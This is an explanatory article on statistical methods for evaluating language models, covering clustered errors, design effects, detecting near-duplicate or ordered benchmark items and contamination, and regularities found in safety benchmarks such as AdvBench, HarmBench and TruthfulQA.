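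Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap both become unreliable when there are few clusters, because they estimate how much sources differ using only the sources in the test. With one source, the deviations from the score add up to zero and every bootstrap sample is identical, so both methods give a standard error of zero. With two sources of equal size, half the bootstrap samples contain the same source twice, and the estimated variance is on average half the true variance. For k equal clusters, the average estimate is (k − 1)/k of the true variance, and any single estimate can be much further off. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb from econometrics that calls for about 50 clusters.

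Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions, neither the usual interval nor Miller's clustered version reached the stated coverage on small tests. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate reached it at every size. The comparison favoured that model because it had also generated the simulated data. But when Bowyer and colleagues changed the assumptions behind the data, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones.

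### Templates in GSM-Symbolic

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, the statistician Guang Qiu measured the effect of clustering by drawing many small tests from larger benchmarks. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, turns school mathematics questions into templates whose names and numbers can change. A small mathematics model answered 20 versions of each of 250 templates. Qiu drew tests of 100 problems, keeping the mix of difficulty fixed and varying the number of templates, with 1,000 draws for each number. Coverage is the share of draws in which a 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool of problems.

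| Templates × versions of each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, usual interval | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula ignores templates. With ten templates, it missed the true score about half the time, and a difference of 10 points between two models could have been noise. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in success on individual versions, and this share is ρ. With ρ that high, going from five versions per template to ten lowers the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%.

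The simple design effect underestimates the difference between the top and bottom rows. Qiu estimated ρ as 0.74 from a separate set of questions, which gives a ratio of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8. On the remaining questions, the standard deviation with ten templates was 3.5 times that with 100. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the tests with 100 templates used much of the pool, including 30 of the 40 available at the hardest level.

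A test that included every template in the pool would have no uncertainty from the choice of templates. Drawing t of T templates without repeats multiplies the variance from that choice by 1 − t/T, a factor called the finite-population correction. At the hardest level, the 100-template tests used 30 of the 40 templates, so their factor is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. The ten-template tests used three, so their factor is 0.925. The correction therefore reduces the standard deviation far more for the 100-template tests, which increases the ratio between the two standard deviations. With the correction, the predicted ratio was 3.49, and the measured ratio was 3.52.

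The correction applies to claims about the score on that pool. If the claim covers templates that nobody has written yet, the pool is itself a sample, so using all of it still leaves some uncertainty.

### Repositories in SWE-bench Verified

Questions from the same source are not always redundant. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software problems from the code repositories of 12 separate projects. Qiu analysed the public results of 129 systems and found a median ρ of only 0.034 within repositories. Adjusting for task difficulty reduced the median to 0.012, so repositories differ partly because some have harder tasks.

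Even a low ρ has an effect when a few repositories supply all the tasks. The standard deviation of the average score was 7.1 points for 40 random tasks and 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories, so those 40 tasks gave about as much evidence as 26 random ones. Drawing repositories with equal probability also changed the mix of tasks, which made the average score 3 to 4 points too low, a bias that no adjustment for clustering corrects.

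With so few sources, the cluster bootstrap was worse than ignoring clustering. Its intervals covered the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one, where every interval had zero width. The usual interval, which ignores clustering, still covered the true score 83% of the time with one repository.

Pilot data can provide the missing estimate of how much sources differ. Qiu estimated ρ from ten other systems' results and widened the usual interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). This raised coverage to between 94% and 95%, even with a single repository. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot with templates from 15 other questions raised coverage to between 93% and 98%.

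A pilot can also help a team choose questions. A team that wanted a standard deviation below 4 points on GSM-Symbolic would have chosen two versions of each of 50 templates based on the pilot. The predicted and measured standard deviations for that design were both 3.9 points. Accurate predictions again required the finite-population correction. On SWE-bench, leaving it out made the predicted increase in the standard deviation 25% to 35% too high, because a test with eight repositories used most of the ten that had enough tasks.

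Pilots have limits:

- Small pilots are unreliable. With six questions on GSM-Symbolic, predictions for ten templates ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. With 15, they ranged from 11% too low to 16% too high. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as those from ten.
- The value of ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark. It ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of SWE-bench systems, so a prediction that is right for a typical system can be wrong for a particular one.
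- The method did not work when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The widened intervals then covered the true score only 76% of the time with ten templates.
- The pilot and the test must not share sources. In Qiu's first analysis, easier and harder templates from the same original question appeared on both sides. Separating them left the single-attempt results unchanged, but lowered the estimated ρ for 16 attempts from 0.42 to 0.28. Part of that drop may have come from having fewer distinct questions in the pilot.

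### Two estimates for DiagnosticIQ

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, report a much larger design effect. Their benchmark has 5,180 questions, all derived from 118 expert rules, about which repair to choose when an industrial machine's sensors show certain readings. They report a mean ρ of 0.896 within rules. With about 44 questions per rule, the design effect is about 40 and the effective sample size about 130. For a model with 75% accuracy, the half-width of the 95% interval rises from 1.2 points to 7.5.

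Other results from De Silva and colleagues suggest a much lower ρ. When they treated each rule's accuracy as a single observation, the interval's average half-width was 4.14 points, compared with 1.28 for the usual interval. Intervals 3.2 times as wide imply a design effect of about 10, a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. Models got all of a rule's questions right or all of them wrong in only 7.3% of combinations of model and rule, whereas a ρ near 0.9 would mean this happened in nearly all of them.

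The figure of 0.896 may describe a rule's average instead of single questions. The average of 44 results is much more stable than one result, and its reliability is about 0.9 if ρ is 0.2. De Silva and colleagues call the wider interval a looser bound and use the narrower ones in their main results. An auditor who sees a very high ρ can make the same check by calculating each cluster's accuracy and counting how many are near 0% or 100%.

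The leading models are hard to separate even with the narrower intervals. The difference between the top two had a p-value of 0.15 in a test that treated all questions as independent, and 0.51 in a test that compared the models rule by rule.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answer the same questions, an analyst can subtract one model's result from the other's on each question and apply the clustered formula to the differences. Subtracting cancels out difficulty that affects both models equally. *Who Gets Named* therefore does not apply the design effect for its prompts to comparisons between models, because that would correct in the wrong direction. The differences can still cluster if, for example, one model is better at law and the other at chemistry.

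The design effect can differ widely between pairs of models on the same test. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) took the ten best models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and compared each model with the next in rank. Across the nine pairs, the median correlation ρ between score differences in the same subject was 0.001, and the median design effect was 1.88. Three of the pairs had design effects of 6.7, 11.5 and 31.5.

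The largest design effect was for the models in fourth and fifth place, which were 6.6 points apart. Their ρ was only 0.036, but an average subject has 859 questions. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take 432 questions without clustering but 13,621 with it, more than the benchmark contains. For fifth and sixth place, the number rises from 5,786 to 39,009. The third pair with a large design effect was only 0.08 points apart, too close to separate even without clustering. The benchmark was therefore too small to separate six pairs once clustering was taken into account, up from four.

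Because there were only fourteen clusters, Kotawala resampled the subjects 1,000 times, and at least five pairs remained unresolved in 99.9% of the resamples. The choice of grouping affected the result more. Random groups left four pairs unresolved, and splitting each subject in half left five. Grouping questions into four levels of difficulty left all nine unresolved, but those levels came from the same models' results and were unrelated to the questions' sources.

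### When the formula fits without a shared source

The design effect formula works for any grouping that explains variance in the results. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that has no source labels but can be divided into 35 cells by subject and difficulty level. Qiu treated these cells as sources and drew tests that each contained every problem from 12 of them. The pilot gave a ρ of 0.40 and a predicted standard deviation 3.14 times that of tests with a fixed mix of cells. The measured ratio was 2.87. Widening the intervals raised their coverage from 58% to 95%.

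The scores varied because some tests happened to have more hard problems than others, although the result looks like strong evidence of shared sources. When every test had the same mix of subjects and levels, the usual interval covered the true score 99% of the time without correction. Qiu therefore recommends fixing the mix of subjects and difficulty first, then estimating ρ for whatever still varies from test to test, such as templates.

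A related mistake is to correct for every grouping whose results correlate. *GYROval* cites work by Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for clustering depends on how researchers drew the sample, not on correlation alone. If a claim concerns only MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, every repetition of the test would include all 14, so the choice of subjects adds no uncertainty. The choice does add uncertainty if the 14 subjects represent many others in a claim about academic knowledge in general. An analyst who is unsure which claim readers will draw can report results with and without clustering. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) did this with 57 subjects, and clustering raised one standard error only from 0.00402 to 0.00414.

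### Current practice

Survey statisticians have used the design effect since at least the 1960s, but language model researchers were late to adopt it. Miller's 2024 paper introduced clustered standard errors to this field, and Bowyer and colleagues added the warning about small tests in 2025.

UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* documents the options for measuring uncertainty in Inspect, an evaluation framework from Britain's AI Security Institute. If a user names the label that defines the clusters, Inspect calculates a clustered standard error. Its standard confidence interval uses Student's t-distribution, which widens the interval when there are few clusters. With ten clusters, the interval extends 2.26 standard errors to either side of the score instead of 1.96, and with two clusters it extends 12.7. For right-or-wrong results, Inspect also offers an interval based on the effective sample size.

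However, clustering is not the default. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* asks for at least an average and an ordinary standard error. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* noted in early 2026 that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. Inspect cannot cluster questions unless each one has a label for its template or source. When a benchmark lacks these labels, an auditor has to find the groups from the questions themselves.

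## How can you find shared structure when sources are not labelled?

An auditor without source labels can still compare the questions by wording, by several models' results, and by order in the file. Each comparison can reveal groups that the others miss, but it can also suggest groups that don't exist.

### Similar wording

The usual method converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor then scores how similar each pair of questions is, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The auditor links pairs that score above a threshold, and linked questions form a group.

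The similarity threshold largely determines which questions are grouped together. Suppose questions A and B have a similarity of 0.86, B and C have 0.84, and A and C have 0.70. A threshold of 0.90 keeps all three separate, and 0.85 groups A with B. At 0.83, all three form one group because B links A and C, even though A and C are not much alike. In a large test set, such chains can join hundreds of questions.

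Golchin and Wetter (2026) note in *Intent Laundering* that there is no generally accepted threshold for near-duplicates. They searched for near-duplicates in two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, at thresholds from 0.70 to 0.99, and ran the same check on samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The samples had to match the safety sets in size, because a question in a larger set has more chances of a close match. In the sample matched to AdvBench's 520 requests, nearly 94% of the problems had no match at a threshold of 0.85. A comparison set on the same subject would be better, since requests about one topic resemble each other even when different people write them.

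Even when the threshold comes from a reference collection, the number of matches depends on the embedding. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, checked whether medical test images had close matches among 1.85 million figures from journal articles. They measured the distance from each of 5,000 figures to its nearest neighbour in the rest of the collection, and set the threshold so that only 1% of these distances fell below it. With one embedding, 19.8% of the images in a benchmark called SLAKE had a match. With another embedding and a threshold set the same way, 4.2% did. They inspected all 20 images that met the stricter standard and found that the matches showed the same kind of scan from the same angle but of different patients, with at most one possible duplicate.

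An auditor can find near-copies by comparing spelling instead of meaning. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, breaks each of its 200 queries into overlapping strings of eight characters. It measures the similarity of two queries by dividing the number of strings they share by the total number of distinct strings in the pair. No two queries were identical, but at a threshold of 0.80, 48 fell into ten groups, the largest with 12 members. All 48 came from a single source of questions about laboratory protocols. Counting each group as one query leaves 162, so *FUSE* concludes that an interval based on 200 independent queries is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

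This factor may be too low, because the group of 12 still counts twelve times in the average. If a model always got a whole group right or wrong together, the 200 queries would be equivalent to only 82 independent ones, and the factor would be 1.56. A factor of 1.11 corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.16 within the groups. An auditor can't tell from wording alone which figure is closer, since the correlation depends on how models perform on the questions.

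### Questions that models get right together

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) looked for structure in models' results. They ran between 8 and 14 models on each of four benchmarks: ANLI (logical inference), HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues), CommonsenseQA, and CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries). For each benchmark, they made a table with a row for each question and a column for each model, then measured the similarity between every pair of rows. One of their measures, Hamming similarity, is the share of models that had the same result on both questions.

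They then shuffled each column separately, which keeps every model's score but moves its correct answers to random questions. On the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, the distribution of similarities differed from that of the shuffled data (p = 0.00002). Tests of single statistics, such as the average or the 95th percentile, gave mixed results. On the news summaries, whose scores are continuous, the average similarity was also significantly higher than after shuffling.

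Ailem and colleagues tested whether this matters for rankings by grouping questions with similar results and rescoring the models. They tried keeping one representative question per group, giving more weight to questions far from the representative, and giving more weight to questions close to it. Some models moved by as many as five places in comparisons of up to 14 models.

The shuffle, however, removes differences in difficulty as well as shared structure. Suppose every model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30% chance on each hard one, and half the questions are easy and half are hard. No two questions share a template, and the results are otherwise independent. A model gets the same result on two easy questions 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), on two hard ones 58% of the time, and on one of each 34% of the time. After the shuffle, every question has a success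 rate of 60%, and a model gets the same result on any two questions 52% of the time. The real table has far more very similar pairs and far more very different pairs than the shuffled one, so a large enough test will reject the null hypothesis.

However, differences in difficulty do not invalidate the usual standard error if the questions are independent draws, so a rejection here is not evidence of clustering.

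The example also shows that one of the statistics, the average Hamming similarity, could never have detected anything. It is 52% both before and after the shuffle because it depends only on how many questions each model got right. Its p-values on the three benchmarks were 0.60, 0.52 and 0.53.

The changes in rank are weak evidence too. Dropping most of the questions makes a ranking noisier whether or not the questions are related. Ailem and colleagues also gave the questions 100,000 random sets of weights, and the top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of them. This amounts to a standard resampling method, the Bayesian bootstrap. The swaps mean that 1,200 questions can't separate the two models, which could just as easily happen if the questions were independent.

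### Keeping both sets of totals

A stricter null hypothesis keeps the number of models that got each question right, as well as each model's score. It comes from the Rasch model, which psychologists use to analyse exams. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the probability of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^(b − θ)),

and the results are otherwise independent. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Significance Tests* (2023) uses the fact that the row and column totals then contain everything the table can reveal about abilities and difficulties. All tables with the same totals are equally likely, so an auditor can compare the real table with the others. Ecologists do the same with tables of which species live where, to allow for common species and hospitable sites.

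Here are the results of six models on two small test sets, with 1 for a correct answer. In each set, the auditor suspected beforehand that questions A and B share a template, and counts the models that have the same result on both questions.

| Question | Test set 1 | Test set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| B | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| C | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| D | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |

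A and B agree for all six models in both sets. If the auditor shuffles each model's column, A and B agree for any one model with probability 1/3, and for all six with probability 1/729. The p-value is therefore 0.0014 for each set.

Keeping the row totals fixed separates the two sets. In set 1, only one table has those totals, so the p-value is 1. A and B agree because both are easy, and the data contain no further evidence about a template. In set 2, every question has three correct answers and every model has two. Those totals allow 1,860 tables. In 20 of them, every model gets the same result on A and B, with one table for each way to choose the three models that get both right. The p-value is 20/1,860, or 0.011.

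Larger tables have too many alternatives to list, but an auditor can sample them with small swaps. If one model got only the first of two questions right and another model got only the second right, exchanging their results on those questions leaves every total unchanged. Repeated swaps can reach every table with the same totals, as *Connecting tables with zero-one entries by a subset of a Markov basis* (2009) explains. Each swap changes only four entries, so the auditor needs many swaps to produce a very different table.

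Even this test can reject the null hypothesis for reasons other than a shared source. For example, models 1 to 3 may be good at law and the others at chemistry. The Rasch model also assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. *Item Response Theory* (2021) points out that the null hypothesis in such tests is always that the whole fitted model holds, not just that the suspected questions are independent. Related AI models are also a problem because, if they make the same mistakes, their results aren't independent evidence. Four of the 12 models that Ailem and colleagues ran on ANLI, for example, were versions of GPT.

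### Yen's Q3

Psychologists often use a statistic called Yen's Q3 to find out which questions belong together. The analyst fits the Rasch model or a similar one, then subtracts the predicted probability of success from each result. The Q3 of two questions is the correlation between their residuals across the AI models tested.

In test set 2, every predicted probability is 0.5, so every residual is 0.5 or −0.5. Q3 is 1 for the pairs A–B and C–D and −1 for the other four pairs, so the average is −1/3. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography* quotes Yen's formula that the expected Q3 for n independent questions is about −1/(n − 1), which is also −1/3 for four questions.

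Because the expected value of Q3 isn't zero, a common rule flags pairs whose Q3 is more than 0.2 above the average. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* takes this rule from simulations by Christensen and colleagues, who found no single correct cut-off. Published cut-offs range from 0.1 to 0.7, according to *Development of an exercise programme for balance abilities*. An analyst can instead derive a cut-off from the data. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which had only 48 observations per table, simulates tables from the fitted model, in which independence holds exactly, and refits the model to each. Its cut-off is the size of Q3 that 5% of simulated pairs exceed.

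Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calculated Q3 for five language-model benchmarks using results from thousands of models. They first removed questions that hardly distinguished between models, and they fitted a more flexible statistical model than Rasch's. The share of question pairs above an adjusted cut-off of 0.20 ranged from 0.2% on GSM8K to 2.1% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They conclude that only a small subset of pairs is affected, and that the cause is probably shared templates or topics.

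A small share of pairs can involve many questions. If all 628 questions kept from TruthfulQA belonged to clusters of 14, each would share a cluster with 13 of the other 627, which is only 2.1% of pairs. An auditor should therefore check whether the flagged pairs form groups and how large those groups are.

### The order of the file

People often write or collect questions in batches, and the file may keep that order. The simplest check for this is the runs test, which counts runs, or unbroken stretches of the same label, such as "correct" or "yes". Suppose a model got 10 of 20 questions right, and its results form only six runs. A random order would give 11 on average. Of the 184,756 ways to arrange ten of each, 3,422 have six runs or fewer, so the p-value is 0.019. An unusually high number of runs is also suspicious, because somebody may have alternated the answers deliberately.

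The runs test sees only one label per question. Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller (2023), in *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors*, use the whole content:

1. Compute an embedding of every item and find its ten nearest neighbours.
2. Record how many places apart in the file each item and its neighbours are.
3. Compare these distances with those between all pairs of items. The statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.
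4. Shuffle the order of the file and recompute the statistic to get a p-value.

Suppose a file of 1,100 questions consists of 100 blocks of 11, each written from its own template. If the embedding places questions from the same template closest together, every question's ten nearest neighbours are within ten places of it in the file, compared with 1.8% of all pairs. The gap between these two proportions is about 0.98, out of a possible 1.

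Cummings and colleagues tried the test on photographs from CIFAR-10. In one case, they inserted 250 consecutive aeroplanes into the middle of 2,500 otherwise random pictures. The p-values were low in almost all of 50 runs, and scores for individual pictures showed where in the file the aeroplanes were. They estimated the p-values using only 25 shuffles and a smoothing method, so the very small values are extrapolations.

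In a sequential test, the auditor examines items as they arrive and can stop at any time. In *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023), an imaginary gambler bets on two items at a time. Suppose the next two answers are one "yes" and one "no", in unknown order. If the sequence is exchangeable, both orders are equally likely, whatever came before. A gambler who suspects streaks bets half the money that the first of the two repeats the previous answer, so each bet multiplies the money by 1.5 or 0.5. Eight wins in a row multiply it by 25.6. In a fair game, the probability of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum is at most 1/20, so an auditor who rejects exchangeability at that point has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

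This is useful while people are still writing a benchmark. For a finished file, an ordinary permutation test is simpler, though betting can still save computing time. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) covers this case, where the data are complete and the analyst draws the shuffles one at a time.

Anyone who has shuffled the file before release has erased this evidence without making the questions any more independent.

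### Published order and contamination

The order of the questions can also help detect contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) reason that if the questions are exchangeable and the model was not trained on the file, it should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. A model that memorised the file may assign that order a higher probability.

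The basic version of the test compares the log-probability the model gives to the file in its published order with the log-probabilities it gives to shuffled copies. A second version divides the file into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions. In each block, it subtracts the average log-probability of shuffled orders from that of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. This version can produce tiny p-values without billions of shuffles.

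Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten test sets, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. The block test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values of 0.16 to 0.48. For sets that appeared ten times or more, the p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰. In another experiment, reliable detection began at about four copies.

On 14 files from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, the statistical test gave a positive result for models that couldn't have seen them because they predate MMLU or were trained only on medical papers. Oren and colleagues suspect that these files were never in random order. A language model can predict a question more easily after a similar one, so it can assign a higher probability to a grouped order than to a shuffled one, even if it has never seen the file.

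The test's later record is mixed. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports that it detected only a few of the deliberately contaminated models. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B on varying shares of six benchmarks, and the p-values didn't track the shares. After training on all of the MMLU questions they used, the p-value was 0.81. Their setup made contamination harder to detect, because they had rewritten the answers, kept the published order only within groups of four, and tested just 100 questions per benchmark. They also couldn't apply the test to GPT-4 or Claude 3, which didn't provide the necessary probabilities. Even so, *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used it as one of three screens to choose supposedly uncontaminated models.

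Control models help distinguish contamination from structure in the test file. Xu and colleagues got a p-value of 0.002 for the model LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA, a set of pathology image questions. But BLIP-2, an older model without medical training, gave 0.0016, and both results disappeared when the researchers reordered the file. They concluded that the file groups questions by source slide. On SLAKE, Qwen2.5-VL gave 0.0005 while two control models gave 0.31 and 0.97, so contamination is a more plausible explanation there.

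The PathVQA results suggest another use for the test. If a model that can't have seen a file assigns a higher probability to its published order than to shuffled orders, the file probably contains groups, and an auditor could look for them with the nearest-neighbour test. This is a proposal, not a published method. A negative result would mean little, because a second control model showed no preference for the published order of PathVQA (p = 1.00).

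Oren and colleagues urge benchmark creators to shuffle their files before release, so that the contamination test is valid. Shuffling would also remove the traces of batches that other auditors need. Creators can meet both needs by shuffling the file and publishing a source label with each question.

### Matching the method to the suspicion

If the auditor suspects reused templates or near-copies, text similarity is the best place to start because it needs no model results and directly identifies the questions involved.

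It is much less useful for questions that look different but that models get wrong for the same reason. Ailem and colleagues found that similar wording went with similar results only for the news summaries. On ANLI, results were related not to the wording of the questions but to people's notes on why a model had failed. In several notes, for instance, people wrote that the model couldn't do arithmetic. To check whether questions share a cause of failure like this, the auditor needs a table of results from many unrelated models and a test that holds both sets of totals fixed.

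If you suspect that questions came in batches or that the collection process changed partway through, you can use order tests, as long as the file is still in its original order. You can test for contamination with the published-order test, which requires access to the model's probabilities and at least one control model that can't have seen the file.

Evidence of shared structure is more convincing when it comes from both the questions' wording and models' results. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) checks ratings of text similarity against residual correlations, on the assumption that questions with overlapping content should also have related results. An auditor can similarly group questions by wording and then estimate the intraclass correlation from models' results. Forming the groups from those same results would be circular,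 because questions grouped for their matching results would correlate by construction. If only results are available, the auditor should use one set of models to form the groups and another to measure the correlation.

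## What regularities have been found in safety benchmarks?

Safety benchmarks check, among other things, whether a model refuses harmful requests, gives true answers and treats social groups alike. Researchers have found that some of the most widely used ones contain near-duplicate items, have answer styles that hint at the correct answer, or give results that depend strongly on wording. Most of these findings are counts or averages, and few rest on a formal statistical test, though some of the patterns are so large that a p-value would add little.

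### Near-copies in AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench consists of 520 harmful requests that a model should refuse. Golchin and Wetter, of the data-labelling company Labelbox, found that over 45% of these requests are near-identical to another at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% are almost exact copies at 0.99. At 0.85, about 89% have a match, compared with just over 6% of the school mathematics problems in the matched GSM8K sample. HarmBench is much less repetitive, with 16% of its requests having a match at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in its own GSM8K sample.

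These figures are descriptive and depend on the chosen threshold. The gap for AdvBench is far too large to be due to chance, though some of it may arise because the requests share a subject.

At the 0.85 threshold, about 57 of AdvBench's requests have no partner and each of the other 463 has at least one, so AdvBench contains at most about 290 distinct requests. If a model always treated both requests in a pair alike, the correct confidence interval would be about 1.4 times as wide as the usual one, and wider if the groups are larger than pairs. Nobody has published the intraclass correlation for AdvBench, which would show how close models come to treating partnered requests alike.

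Golchin and Wetter argue that duplication makes models look safer than they are. *FUSE* holds that its own near-copies leave the expected average unchanged and only make the interval too narrow. Duplication would make models look safer on AdvBench if they refuse the repeated requests more often than the unique ones. This may be the case, because Golchin and Wetter also found that refusals depend heavily on overtly alarming words, which are common in both sets. An auditor could check by comparing refusal rates on the repeated and unique requests.

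Near-copies can come from a single supplier. The 66 laboratory-protocol questions that contain all of those in *FUSE* form only 28 groups.

### Distance from real queries

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots, taken from the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. One measure of similarity compared shared words, giving rare words more weight, and the other compared embeddings.

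| | Shared words | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to real queries. That alone is not surprising, because prompts on any one topic, such as cooking, resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation.

Kaur also used two measures of the distance between whole collections, including the maximum mean discrepancy. The benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.020 from the real queries and 0.014 to 0.022 from each other. Kaur concludes that the two sets cover a narrow and partly redundant region. The similarity figures fit the claim of narrowness, but the redundancy is harder to see when the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from the real queries.

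This comparison is also descriptive. Shuffling the prompts between collections would give a permutation test of the discrepancy, but the test would almost certainly reject the null hypothesis, since nobody expects harmful requests to look like everyday ones.

The main limit, which Kaur acknowledges, is that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly records ordinary use, so a benchmark's distance from it doesn't show how close the benchmark is to real attacks. A good set of attack prompts could be far from ordinary traffic and close to what attackers write. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. The lack of a comparison with real attacks also weakens Golchin and Wetter's claim that the two benchmarks are unrealistic, because they compared the benchmarks with mathematics problems and general descriptions of attackers' behaviour.

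Ordinary traffic is more useful for measuring how often each kind of request occurs. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) multiply a model's failure rate on each category by that category's share of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 84.8% of its requests for sexual content, so its failure rates differed by a factor of seven. But self-harm made up 0.05% of real conversations and sexual content 5.93%. The formula therefore gives about 1 expected failure in 91,000 queries for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content, a factor of about 800. (The published table gives a different product for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark ones, which may not hold if the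 benchmark is narrow.

### Answer style in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. Its original multiple-choice version gives one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones, many of which are paraphrases of each other. If two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct answer, so a test-taker can rule out both without knowing any facts. Picking the option that differs most from the rest also often gives the correct answer.

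In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree he and Mark Kurzeja devised could in theory score 79.6% on TruthfulQA without seeing the question. That figure comes from 256 questions labelled by hand, and Turner later said that a logical error might have made it slightly too high. In their working version, a language model applied the tree's rules and answered about two thirds of questions correctly, against 22.4% for random guessing.

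*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a reply from the benchmark's creators, introduces a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer. It reports that models scored similarly on the old and new versions, with nearly all doing better on the new one. It concludes that models had probably not relied much on the shortcut, since otherwise the extra options in the old version should have helped them.

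This is weak evidence. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. If it used the shortcut to narrow five options to two, it would score 80% on both versions, so the longer list still would not give it an advantage. The creators' original scoring method is a better defence of the early results. It compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer separately, so the options never appeared together in the model's input.

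The new version also has regularities. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on the answer options alone. It picked the correct answer 83% of the time on items not used in training, compared with 50% for guessing. As with any partial-input test, a model that sees the question might not use such shortcuts. Some of the small model's accuracy may also come from knowledge, because many answers are full statements that a well-informed reader can judge without the question.

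*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) removed that ambiguity by using only six features of an answer's style, including its length, how many negations it contains and how much it hedges. A simple classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers as true or false. Even if the two answers to each question count as one observation, the standard error under guessing is below 2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain this result. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Without the negation count, the classifier's accuracy fell to 62.5%.

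Whether this is a fault depends on what the benchmark is used to show. The questions are about misconceptions, so "no" is often the correct answer, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. But a model that tends to deny things would look more truthful on this benchmark than on one where the surprising answer is usually "yes".

They ran the same classifier on 13 other benchmarks and measured the result by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and TruthfulQA's value is 0.715. Two benchmarks of hallucination, in which models must spot invented answers, were worse:

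- **HaluEval QA** reached 0.973. Its invented answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3, so length gives most of them away. Another benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval QA and inherited the problem.
- **MedHallu**, a medical benchmark, reached 0.821. Length alone gave 0.710, so other features of style matter there too.

Namjoo and colleagues then removed the TruthfulQA pairs that contributed most to the pattern, which left 476 of 790. The AUC fell to 0.528 (p = 0.048), which at face value is still a significant leak at the 0.05 level. However, the procedure removed pairs until the AUC was no higher than 0.53, so the result mainly confirms that the procedure reached its target.

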